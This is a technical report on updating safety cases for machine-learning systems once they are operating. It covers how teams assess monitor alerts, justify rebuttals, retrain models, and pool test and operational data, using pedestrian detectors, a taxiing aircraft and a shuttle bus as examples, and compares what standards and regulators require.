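Suppose the camera's mounting has slipped, so that it points half a degree to one side. The detector may still draw a perfect box around a pedestrian in the image, and the count of missed detections may not change. But the car will misjudge the position of a person 50 metres ahead by

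50 × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.44 metres.

The same error could affect how the car stays in its lane or matches a traffic light to the correct lane. If the monitor record cites only the pedestrian claim, the assessor would miss these effects. She also needs a list of the subsystems that use the camera, because a GSN diagram may not show every dependency. Kelly and McDermid warn that one piece of evidence can depend on another without any link between them in the diagram.

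Retraining the detector would not correct the camera's position, but recalibration might. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that the team could respond to this alert by showing either that the drift makes no significant difference to any system that uses the camera, or that more frequent automatic recalibration solves the problem without affecting the user. To show the first, the team would need evidence from more than the pedestrian detector.

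### When is a rebuttal legitimate?

A rebuttal is a documented reason why the counter-evidence does not defeat the claim. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would add it to the dialectic argument as a response to the original challenge claim. They suggest that, after an alert about missed detections, the team might argue that risk remains tolerable because there have been no significant incidents or because other subsystems are compensating. The team might also argue that the alert came from an isolated case in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur.

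A lack of incidents is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the safety case predicts one pedestrian collision every 2 million miles. Over 875,000 miles, a fleet that performs as predicted has a 65% chance of no collision, and a fleet with twice the risk still has a 42% chance.

Compensation by other subsystems can be a better reason, but the assessor has to calculate its effect. If the lidar finds 90% of the people that the camera-based detector misses, the car overlooks 0.20 pedestrians per 1,000 miles at the test rate and 0.23 at the current rate, so the risk has still risen by 15%. If the safety case already relied on the lidar to reach 0.20, the assessor can't use it again to justify the increase. She has to show that 0.23 is tolerable and that the lidar still works in the conditions that cause the camera's errors.

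An explanation based on unusual conditions should be testable. Suppose the extra misses all come from a week of wildfire smoke, and the rate without that week is 2.0. The assessor can predict that the rate in the next period will also be close to 2.0 and agree to reopen the assessment if it isn't. Her rebuttal now assumes that such smoke is rare, which is a new assumption in the safety case and may need its own monitor. If the smoke returns the following summer, the next assessor can read the earlier rebuttal and see that its assumption was wrong. Without that rebuttal, she might call the second episode isolated too.

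Almost every alert has a plausible harmless explanation, and a team under pressure to keep its cars running may accept the first one. Kelly and McDermid describe a similar problem with a warning buzzer in British trains. Drivers who hear it too often may learn to cancel it automatically. This challenges the safety case, which assumed that drivers would act on the warning. A team that closes every alert by blaming the weather is doing much the same thing. It would help to have a second person approve each rebuttal and to count how many of each monitor's alerts are rebutted.

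### Restrict, revise or retrain?

If the assessor finds no rebuttal, the team has to act. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's examples include keeping the system out of a particular environment, limiting its speed and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They would update the safety case for this interim period and state the restriction at its top level. In the hilly city, a lower speed limit would give cars more time to react to people they detect late. A car at 20 mph needs about 44% of the braking distance it needs at 30 mph. But the detector would still fail to meet SR1, and slower driving wouldn't make it detect the people it misses entirely. The interim safety case therefore has to be based on the car's speed instead of a claim that the detector meets SR1.

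Picardi and colleagues expect the conclusion of the assessment to depend on human judgement (how much software can help is a separate question). They call the written result a change impact report, and it explains how people reached their conclusion. A developer who just wants to improve the model can also start the process without an alert.

The team then chooses an update strategy. If operating restrictions keep the system away from the problem, the team can leave the model alone and narrow the scope of the safety case to match. If the model is adequate on steep streets but the safety case lacks the evidence to show it, new tests there might be enough. If the model performs badly there and the company wants to operate there, the team will probably have to retrain it.

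Kelly and McDermid also consider weakening a requirement. Raising SR1's limit to 4.0 would make the diagram consistent again, but the team could justify it only by showing from the hazard analysis that a car with that many misses is acceptably safe. Kelly and McDermid warn that any repair can damage another part of the argument, so engineers have to assess its effects as they assessed the effects of the original alert. Retraining, for example, puts the old test results in doubt.

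Picardi and colleagues want the team to plan retraining and assurance together. Transfer learning, for example, keeps some layers of a neural network fixed and trains the others on new data. This preserves some of what the model has learned and may reduce how much assurance work the team must repeat. The team then reapplies only the affected parts of AMLAS. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends matching the amount of testing to the change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check that the system can still do what it could before, but changes to core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

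### Which parts of the case survive retraining?

Suppose the monitor for the earlier speech recognition model, which was trained on adult voices, shows that children have started to use the system, and the team decides to retrain the model with recordings of children. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes earlier work that sorts the elements of a safety case after a change into those to reuse, recheck or revise. Sorting the elements in this example might give the following result.

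| Part of the safety case | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to recognise the command "stop" | Reuse | It matters whoever is speaking |
| Hazard analysis | Revise | A child may give a command that the system should not obey |
| Context that limits the training data to adults | Revise | It is no longer true |
| Adult recordings and their labels | Reuse | The recordings haven't changed |
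| Claim that the data set is balanced | Revise | It now has to represent children as well |
| Adult test recordings | Reuse | They are still suitable if nobody has trained a model on them |
| Adult test results | Revise | They describe the old model |
| Assumptions about the microphone | Recheck | The developers chose it for adult voices |

The team also needs test results for children and evidence that it collected and labelled their recordings properly. In a similar example, Picardi and colleagues suggest that old data and the frozen parts of a model may not need new assurance work. This seems reasonable for the data, but freezing some layers doesn't preserve the old test results, because changes to the other layers can still affect how the model responds to any voice. Most of the saving probably comes from not having to collect, label and justify the adult recordings again.

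An overall improvement can hide worse recognition of adults' commands. Suppose 90% of commands come from adults, and the safety requirement is to recognise at least 96% of these.

| Model | Adults | Children | All commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 97.0% | 70.0% | 94.3% |
| After retraining | 95.5% | 92.0% | 95.2% |

The new model is better on average but no longer meets the requirement for adults. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against deploying an update just because its average benchmark performance has improved. For systems that keep changing, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an argument pattern in which the team compares each version with the previous one and keeps dated evidence that it can trace to earlier versions. The team should also test each version against the fixed requirement, because small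 losses can add up across versions.

Retraining makes the record for the non-adult voice monitor obsolete, because the monitor's rationale was that the evidence covered only adults. If the new recordings come from children aged eight and over, the team needs a monitor for younger speakers, with a new threshold and rationale. The team should archive the old record, because people will need it to understand past alerts.

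Updating the justification only for the monitors that the team modifies, as Picardi and colleagues propose, may not be enough. Suppose another monitor measures how often users repeat a command, and fires when the rate is 20% higher than in tests of the old model. If the team left this monitor unchanged, its baseline would come from a model no longer in use. Someone should therefore review every monitor record at each release, even though some, such as the one for the microphone's firmware, may need only a new version number.

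### Problems that transfer assurance leaves open

Picardi and colleagues name three challenges, one for each stage of their process. The first, during initial development, is identifying which combinations of conditions affect the model. Ten conditions with five levels each produce almost 10 million combinations. If engineers could trace a problem to a small region of the possible inputs, they would need less new data and could keep more of the model.

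If a model performs poorly on one subclass of objects, a team doing change analysis could collect more data, label the subclass separately, or exclude it from the scope of the safety case. Each option has benefits and drawbacks, and the paper gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

The challenge for redevelopment is that there is no strategy for partially assuring a model that learns in increments. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a possible part of the answer. They treat the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as a point in a space, and look for a region T around the current point in which every model still meets an old requirement. For every set of parameters θ′ in T,

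E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ,

where φ is a measure of poor performance on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the inputs of the old task, and δ is the highest acceptable value. In their experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy. With δ = 0.04, every model in the region would recognise at least 96% of adult commands. The team could then train on children's voices and, if the new parameters fell outside T, move them to the nearest point inside it.

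This would support the claim about adults without another full evaluation, whatever data the team used for the update. But it guarantees nothing about children, and the region may be too small to allow much learning. The guarantee also has some probability of failure, because engineers estimate the average from a limited sample. It applies to the old mix of adult voices, so it wouldn't help if that mix had changed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on standard image sets, hate speech classification and adaptation to several languages, which is far from a safety case for a car.

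The wider problem of how a safety case should change in response to operational evidence is also unsolved. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for "continuous assurance cases", where this evidence can strengthen a claim as well as challenge it, but leaves the rules for doing so to future research.

### Who acts when the developer does not operate the system?

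The manufacturer of an AI system usually understands the model better than the hospital that uses it every day. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* tells manufacturers to divide responsibilities clearly with the adopter, the organisation that uses the system. They must agree how to monitor the model, since the manufacturer won't always be on site, and have fail-safes ready in case its performance declines. They must also agree who will implement changes to the model and who will manage their effect on the safety requirements. If a manufacturer claims it can integrate and monitor the system without the adopter's input, the guidance recommends asking for clear evidence.

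In Great Britain, the developer of a medical device is legally responsible for surveillance after sale. *Understanding post-market surveillance of medical devices*, from the regulator MHRA, explains that the developer must collect and analyse data on safety and performance, report safety issues to MHRA, and investigate their root cause. The adopter should agree a data collection plan with the developer, including a time limit for each task, and name someone to provide the data. The adopter should also report safety concerns directly to MHRA.

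Suppose pathologists at one hospital start to find cancer outside the area that an AI system has marked on their slides. The hospital can stop using the markings that day and ask its pathologists to examine whole slides without them. It also has the pathologists' diagnoses, which are the nearest thing to ground truth. The manufacturer can compare the hospital with others, investigate the model and work out which claims in its safety case are in doubt. But it may need the hospital to explain that the laboratory has just changed its tissue stain. The hospital may also have to report the problem first, since MHRA found at the AI Airlock workshop that manufacturers' surveillance tended to be limited and to follow incidents.

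*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that manufacturers of health IT systems covered by NHS England's clinical safety standards must share their clinical safety case report with the organisation that deploys the system. The report describes the identified risks, the controls built into the system and any controls the deployer has to provide. The deployer must then assess the risks in its own setting. Manufacturers do not have to share the internal risk management documents they produce under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. A hospital that wants the monitor records should therefore ask for them before it signs a contract.

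In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a letter from NHS England and MHRA, Thompson and Tallon say that contracts should give healthcare organisations the right to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model. If the manufacturer retrains the model, a hospital with those rights can ask which monitor records the update has made obsolete and check its own controls before using the new version.

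## How much of the impact assessment can be automated?

Software already does the first part of the work by counting missed pedestrians and comparing the rate with a threshold. People disagree about whether it could also work out what an alert means for the safety case. Picardi and colleagues do not expect the assessment to be automated, because it relies on human expertise and judgement.

Research on dynamic safety cases gives software a larger role. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that engineers should rarely update an argument, and that one needing an update after operation begins was invalid from the start. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed putting through-life assurance into practice. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli's slides based on that paper, describes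 the aim as continuously computing confidence in, and updating the reasoning about, the safety of current operations. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* goes further and calls for automated development and assessment of safety cases for systems that reconfigure themselves during operation. If a vehicle replaces a software module mid-journey, an engineer has no time to review the argument before the vehicle relies on the new module.

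### Rules that edit the argument

To build a dynamic safety case, engineers identify the uncertain points in the argument and link each one to a measurable variable. Software monitors these variables, updates its confidence in the related claims and responds according to rules the engineers wrote in advance.

Habli gives two example rules. Under the first, if traffic density doesn't stay below the limit assumed in the argument, the software removes the branch that depends on this assumption. Under the second, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

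The first rule needs nobody's judgement at the time, but it gives the same result for a density 1% over the limit as for one at twice the limit. An engineer who knew where the limit came from might find that the branch still holds at 1% over. The rule also doesn't assess whether the rest of the argument is strong enough without the branch. Under the second rule, a person makes the assessment, so even this proposal for automation relies on one of the steps that Picardi and colleagues reserve for people.

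*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes recalculating numerical confidence during a mission, because the system itself can use the result, and updating the written argument between missions, because it exists mainly to convince people.

### Recalculating confidence on a runway

The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the claim is that the true distance stays below 2 metres. The estimate can't confirm the claim by itself, because the network may be wrong.

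Asaadi and colleagues therefore added a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model of how related quantities change over time. It combines the image, the neural network's estimates of position and heading, the aircraft's earlier positions and a check for unusual images. It then calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each of nine bands across the runway, now and up to about two seconds ahead. The claim counts as false if the probability that the aircraft is 2 metres or more from the line is at least 30%. The software uses the result to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

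The probability model was tested in a flight simulator. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, a neural network trained only in clear weather recognised 1% of the positions outside the limit. The probability model recognised 99% of them, but it also rejected 20% of the positions within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the neural network recognised 20% of the positions outside the limit and the probability model recognised 80%. With a neural network trained in both clear and overcast conditions, the probability model correctly classified 100% of the positions, both outside and within the limit, in all three tests.

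These are good results for a decision the aircraft has to make within seconds, although they come from simulation and the 30% threshold rests partly on engineering judgement. They are not an impact assessment. If the aircraft keeps stopping on cloudy days, someone still has to connect this with the clear-weather training data and choose between restricting flights and retraining the network.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the same aircraft to show how software could update a risk estimate between missions. It addresses practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and, because nothing goes wrong, don't notice that the risk has risen.

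One safeguard disconnects the neural network when the aircraft strays too far from the line. In their illustrative figures, it worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. To use the runway more efficiently, the operators then let the aircraft stray further before disconnecting the network. In the next 10 taxi operations, the safeguard met its original requirement only 6 times. Adding these results to the tests gives

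(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71.

The software enters this figure into a model of how an accident could develop, along with an updated estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. The probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by 49%, from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures fall in the same "low" risk category, so a program that compared only the categories would report no change. When the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the original. This exceeds the safety target, which the calculation can show before any aircraft has left the runway.

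Denney and Pai state that their method assumes testing represents operation. Their example puts this assumption in doubt, because the operators changed the safeguard after the tests. The 32 tests used the old setting and outnumber the 10 operations that used the new one. Those 10 operations alone give a success rate of 60%, but they are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Should the team pool test and operational data?

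The same problem can arise with a pedestrian detector. Suppose its safety case claims a miss rate of no more than 25 in 10,000 encounters. Testing produced 20 misses in 10,000 encounters, and operation has so far produced 15 in 5,000.

The gamma distribution is a common model for an unknown rate. It has two parameters, called the shape and the rate. Here the shape is the number of misses and the rate parameter is the number of encounters. If λ is the detector's true miss rate, the test data give

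λ ~ Gamma(20, 10,000), so P(λ > 0.0025) ≈ 0.13.

Pooling the test and operational data gives

λ ~ Gamma(35, 15,000), so P(λ > 0.0025) ≈ 0.32.

The probability that the detector exceeds its limit has more than doubled, but it probably still meets the claim. From the operational data alone, we would conclude that it probably does not.

| Data used | Average estimate of the miss rate | Probability that it exceeds 0.0025 |
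|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 13% |
| Testing and operation, pooled | 0.0023 | 32% |
| Operation, plus testing at a quarter of its weight | 0.0027 | 58% |
| Operation only | 0.0030 | 73% |

If the team has programmed the cars to slow down when this probability passes 50%, the cars will do so under the last two options but not under pooling. The software can calculate every row correctly, but those calculations don't determine which row to use.

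The difference in miss rate between testing and operation could easily be chance, but the data are too few to rule out a real change. If the rate were the same in both, each of the 35 misses would have a one-in-three chance of having occurred in operation, because a third of the encounters did. The probability of 15 or more misses in operation would then be about 15%.

The monitor record can help the assessor decide whether to pool the test results with later figures. If the alert came from a monitor that checks whether the streets in the test data resemble those where the cars now drive, the alert is evidence against pooling. An assessor who knows why the monitor exists will give the test results less weight or leave them out. If the figures came from a routine monthly check, and the detector version, cameras and operating area all match the record, pooling is reasonable. Software can compare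 the version numbers, but it can't determine that an alert undermines the test data unless someone has recorded this connection in machine-readable form.

### Separate estimates for each situation

The choice becomes easier if the team knows the conditions in which the misses occurred. The same 35 misses might divide like this.

| Weather | Testing | Operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 15 in 9,500 | 6 in 4,000 | 21 in 13,500 |
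| Wet | 5 in 500 | 9 in 1,000 | 14 in 1,500 |

The miss rate in each kind of weather is about the same in testing and operation, so the team can reasonably pool the data within each row. But wet conditions account for 20% of encounters in operation, compared with 5% in testing. Weighting the pooled rates by the current mix gives

0.8 × (21 ÷ 13,500) + 0.2 × (14 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.0031,

which is above the limit, even though the detector hasn't changed. Pooling all the data without separating the weather gave 0.0023 and hid the problem.

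Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for making such estimates and updating them during operation. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain, high wind and darkness. They then write a contract for each component. Its assumptions describe how likely each situation is, and its guarantees describe how reliably the component works in each one.

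CUBICS expresses both as opinions in subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps a separate figure for lack of evidence. With r successes and s failures, an opinion about a guarantee consists of

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

The estimated probability of success is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. This share, called the base rate, is usually a half. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50%. As evidence accumulates, the uncertainty approaches zero.

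The software may be unable to identify the car's situation with certainty, so CUBICS can divide an observation among several situations. If the estimated probability is 80% for dry weather and 20% for rain, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a miss to the dry record and 0.2 to the wet one. CUBICS then combines the guarantees into an overall estimate for the component, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

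Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS in a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, though they were less certain for the rarer situations. The simulation always gave the software the true situation, so the software never had to divide an observation between situations.

They then applied CUBICS to an object detector trained on BDD100K, a set of driving images, and estimated what share of the people in the validation images the detector found.

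| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The combined figure doesn't show the poor performance in fog. CUBICS weighted and combined the situations and produced the same overall detection rate of 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. Part of this uncertainty came from situations with little data, and part from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

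Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers improve the model where performance is clearly poor and collect more data where it looks adequate but uncertain. They put the foggy images in the second group, which is odd for an estimate of 25%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 44%, so the detector already looks much worse in fog than on a clear day. But that interval assumes 22 independent observations, and several of those people may have appeared in the same image, so someone has to look at the images before interpreting the estimate.

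Misidentified weather can also distort an estimate based on little data. In another test, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations, and the estimate for fog rose visibly after even a small transfer. Under their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day evidence, or about 28 detections and 15 misses, would raise the estimate for fog from 25% to 51%. The same transfer would cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would also appear better supported, even though they conclude that such errors mainly make the situations harder to tell apart and don't lead to overconfidence.

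CUBICS has several other limits for impact assessment. It requires a check of whether each output was right, which the experiment did with labelled images but a fleet would have to do with hand-labelling or a proxy. It weights old and new observations equally, so years of good results could hide a recent decline. It counts missing a person close to the car the same as missing one far away. Every extra condition multiplies the number of situations, many of which would then have hardly any data. CUBICS also gives no estimate for a situation that nobody defined.

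The contracts could eventually form part of a modular argument. For example, a planner might depend on the assumption that the detector finds pedestrians reliably, and the detector's guarantee for the current situation could serve as evidence for that assumption. If the guarantee weakened in fog, support for the assumption would weaken too, without requiring a single statistical model of the whole car. Herd and colleagues propose this but have tested only individual components. In a real car, the calculation might also need to allow for the planner compensating for some of the detector's errors, or for both components failing in the same conditions.

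### What can tools trace?

Software can follow an alert through a safety case only if it can read the links between the parts. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *ACCESS* that people have historically written assurance cases by hand and evaluated them through a lengthy process. Kelly and McDermid describe the "ripple effect" that one change can have through a safety case, which is hard to follow in poorly structured documents. Their rules for tracing damage through a GSN diagram would suit a program well, because each rule depends only on an element's type and connections.

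AdvoCATE, the tool that Denney and Pai are developing, already supports some of these links. It imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates safety indicators and connects them to goals and assumptions in the argument. A table shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its threshold conditions. An assessor who sees a red entry can find the related claim without searching the whole safety case.

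Denney and Pai also outline a formal check that the indicators and the argument match. Every quantity in the argument should have an indicator, and the argument should contain the reasoning behind each indicator. The argument may also include reasoning that no indicator represents. This is sensible, but it means a safety case can pass the check while part of its reasoning no longer holds. For example, all the indicators could be green while a justification relies on a test method that engineers have since found flawed.

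*Towards Continuous Assurance With Formal Verification And Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a single traceable workflow for assurance during design, operation and later changes to the system. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, addresses the automatic creation of safety cases. Generating an argument automatically may save drafting time, but a tool can't recover reasons that were never recorded.

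A language model could do more with written reasons than a program that follows fixed rules. It could read the monitor record and the safety case, suggest which claims an alert affects, and draft the change impact report. Picardi and colleagues did not discuss this, and none of the experiments described here tested it. A team could try it on past alerts by giving the model the documents as they stood at the time and comparing its list of affected claims with the assessors' list. Claims the model leaves out deserve the most attention, because an engineer can easily cross out an extra claim but is less likely to check one that never appeared on the list.

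### Which fields of the record need a reader?

Ordinary software can use part of most fields in a monitor record if the team stores that part as structured data. The table divides the work for the thirteen fields described earlier. A language model might help with the last column, but an engineer would have to check its answers.

| Field | What software can do | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
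| Dependent claim | Find the claim and trace its links | Whether each linked element is really affected |
| Measurement and trigger | Calculate the rate and raise the alert | Whether the count still includes the right events |
| Model and data versions | Compare them with the versions in use | Whether a difference matters to the claim |
| Origin of the threshold | Repeat the calculation with new data | Whether its assumptions still hold |
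| Known monitor failures | Run checks for late or missing data | Whether a new kind of fault could explain the alert |
| Planned response, owner and review date | Apply a preset restriction, notify the owner and track deadlines | Whether the planned response suits this alert |
| Gap between proxy and target | Apply a correction, if someone has measured one | Whether the proxy has become misleading |
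| Consequence of failure | Sort alerts by a severity score | Who could come to harm in the present circumstances |
| Reason for the choice and meaning of a trigger | Display them with the alert | What they imply for the safety case |

The entry for the origin of the missed-detections threshold shows why the format matters. An engineer can understand "Testing comfortably exceeded SR1", but a program needs separate values for the test rate (2.0), the trigger (2.2) and the limit (3.0), all in the same unit. The record should also keep the sentence, because a reader can't tell from the numbers why the team accepted that margin.

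Engineers can also turn part of a reason into a condition that software checks. For the pooling decision, the record might specify that the software combines test and operational data only while the detector version, camera type and operating area match those in the tests. If any of these changed, the software would show the two estimates separately and flag the decision for assessment. This would prevent some careless pooling, but only when the change was one the engineers had thought to list. If reflective coats became fashionable and made the detector less accurate, all three conditions would still match and the software would keep pooling the data.

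## What do standards and regulators require?

Most standards and regulations for safety-related AI expect developers to plan how they will monitor a system in use. Fewer connect each monitor to a safety argument, and few, if any, explicitly require a written reason for every monitored variable.

Seven documents illustrate the differences. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, an international specification on AI safety, concern road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The NHS supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, covers medicine, as does the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2025. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of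 safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems in many sectors, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows its text with the July 2026 changes.

| Document | Must developers say what they monitor? | Justify the threshold? | Give the reason for each variable? | Link it to a safety argument? | Binding? |
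|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Yes | Partly: an indicator needs a threshold and evidence | Only through the claim | Yes | No, voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | It has a clause on measures during operation | Unclear from the clause headings | Unclear from the clause headings | It has a clause on assurance arguments | No, voluntary specification |
| EASA concept paper | Yes | Partly: thresholds serve to check design assumptions | Only through those assumptions | Partly, to the safety assessment | No, guidance |
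| NHS supplement to AMLAS | Yes, for data drift and safety requirements | Partly: developers justify their performance metrics | Partly, for the same metrics | Yes, through AMLAS | No, guidance |
| FDA draft guidance | Yes, in a monitoring plan | Not expressly | Not expressly | To risk management, with no safety case | No, draft guidance |
| Adelard | Yes | Partly: limits depend on where the system is safe and effective | For monitors of a model's internal state | Yes | No, commissioned report |
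| EU AI Act | Yes, in a monitoring plan | Not expressly | Partly: the rationale for key design choices | No | Yes, in stages |

### A safety performance indicator in detail

According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 prescribes the topics that a developer must address in a safety case. It doesn't prescribe a design. One of the required topics is the safety performance indicator (SPI), which *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* defines as a metric, supported by evidence, that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim" in the safety case.

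Unlike an ordinary performance figure, an SPI is tied to a claim in the safety case. In the post's example, smooth cornering makes passengers more comfortable but may have little to do with how often a vehicle crashes, so a company would usually track it as a key performance indicator with no role in the safety case.

The same measurement could become an SPI on a driverless shuttle bus that carries standing passengers. The following values are illustrative.

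- Claim: cornering in normal service does not make standing passengers fall.
- Metric: corners per 10,000 in which the sideways acceleration exceeds 1.5 m/s².
- Threshold: 5 such corners per 10,000.
- Evidence: trials with standing volunteers, and calibration records for the bus's accelerometer.

Sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the corner. On a corner with a 15-metre radius, the bus's sideways acceleration is 1.35 m/s² at 4.5 m/s and 1.67 m/s² at 5 m/s. A software update that makes the bus corner about 1 mph faster could therefore violate the SPI without causing a collision.

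A claim can be false even while its indicator stays within the threshold. Here, the bus may turn so suddenly that someone falls before the acceleration reaches 1.5 m/s². An assessor needs to know about this gap, which the four items above don't cover.

Ratiu and colleagues trace SPIs through the whole standard. Clause 16.1.1 requires developers to include them in the safety case, and later clauses cover how to define them, collect violations and use the data to improve the product. The standard grades the more detailed prompts under these clauses from "mandatory" down to "recommended", with a separate label for pitfalls. One prompt requires SPIs where the evidence for safety is difficult to reproduce, and another highly recommends metrics for a company's safety culture.

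The prompt on risk mitigation comes closest to requiring a reason for a threshold. It highly recommends that developers use leading metrics to estimate the remaining risk, then compare their predictions with lagging results and recalibrate. Suppose the bus company expects one fall for every 100 corners over the limit. After 300 such corners it should see about 3 falls, but passengers report 9. If the estimate were right, 9 or more falls would have a probability of about 0.4%. Either the limit is too lax or something else, such as hard braking, is making people fall. The company can make this comparison only if it recorded the expected rate of falls as well as the limit.

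A developer could still satisfy the definition of an SPI with an entry such as "Corners above 1.5 m/s²: maximum 5 per 10,000. Supports claim G7. Evidence: trial report 12." This is more useful to an assessor than a bare list of variables because she can find the claim that the metric supports. But she can't see that the volunteers in the trial were all holding a handrail. If the operator later removes some handrails to make room for wheelchairs, the threshold will no longer be justified, even though the metric will stay the same.

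Ratiu and colleagues consider it feasible to attach SPIs to only some of the claims in a large safety case. The scope of UL 4600, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptably complete safety case. Philip Koopman, who led the work on UL 4600, explains in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers need to address only the items that matter for their product. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers many kinds of vehicle, but it leaves developers to decide which claims to monitor.

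ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on assurance arguments and on measures during operation. A developer could easily connect the two by citing an assurance claim for each monitor. The clause headings alone don't show that the specification requires this, or a reason for each threshold.

### Aviation and nuclear power

EASA's concept paper says that before an aircraft enters service, the applicant should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that design assumptions hold, and decide which data to record for later safety assessment. The system should also be able to monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain.

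For the taxiing aircraft described earlier, the applicant might assume that the camera can see the centre line in 98% of operations, set a threshold of 95%, and evaluate it every three months. A reader could see from this entry what the threshold is for. The applicant could instead list "image contrast", with its own threshold and evaluation period, without recording which assumption it checks. That would go against the purpose of the guidance, though a reviewer working through a checklist might accept it.

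The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would make its approach a more formal part of aviation rules.

Adelard doubts that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component by itself for use in nuclear power, so a developer would have to justify the whole system around it. Adelard's report divides monitors into environment, internal health and behaviour monitors, the same three kinds as in the defence templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. Each monitor needs a recovery strategy, which will often be a handover to a person because no conventional system can do the AI component's job.

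Adelard argues that monitors must limit an AI system so that it stays both safe and effective. It derives the safe region from the hazard analysis and the effective region from specifications and tests. The operational envelope, where the system should normally work, ought to lie inside both.

Suppose a model controls the flow of coolant through a pipe. The plant is safe at 40 to 100 litres per second, tests cover 50 to 90, and the operational envelope is 55 to 85.

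| Flow (litres per second) | What the reading means |
|---|---|
| 87 | Outside normal operation, but safe and within the tests |
| 95 | Safe, but the tests don't show that the model works here |
| 105 | Unsafe |

An alarm at 85 would sound in all three cases. If the record contains only that number, the operator may shut down the plant at 87 or feel reassured at 95. She needs the boundaries of all three regions and the source of each to tell the cases apart.

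The report comes close to requiring developers to justify the choice of variable for health monitors. Many of these monitors use a confidence value that the model itself produces. Adelard warns against treating this value as a probability, and asks developers to establish exactly which properties a health monitor measures and whether they are a suitable sign of the system's health. It doesn't explicitly ask for the same for environment or behaviour monitors. It also advises against relying heavily on monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs, because they depend on the training data and share many of the model's weaknesses.

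ONR's binding requirements include the conditions attached to nuclear site licences, but not Adelard's recommendations. Condition 23 requires a site's operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety. If a monitor enforces one of these limits, the condition comes close to legally requiring the operator to give the reason for the monitor's threshold. A monitor that only tracks a model's confidence may not enforce any such limit.

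### Medicine

The NHS supplement tells manufacturers to assign a data drift requirement to the ML component and satisfy it at deployment. If the model receives data unlike any it has processed before, it should still be able to make predictions or flag a safety warning.

A manufacturer could meet this with software that compares the brightness of new scans and training scans. If the software raises an alert two years later, the assessor can see that brightness has drifted, but she can't tell whether the team chose to monitor it because the model misreads dark scans or because it was easy to measure. In the first case, she should check the recent diagnoses at once.

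Even the reference to the safety argument may not help her, because the supplement lists the drift requirement under strategy S6.2 of the AMLAS deployment argument in its summary table but under S6.4 in the text.

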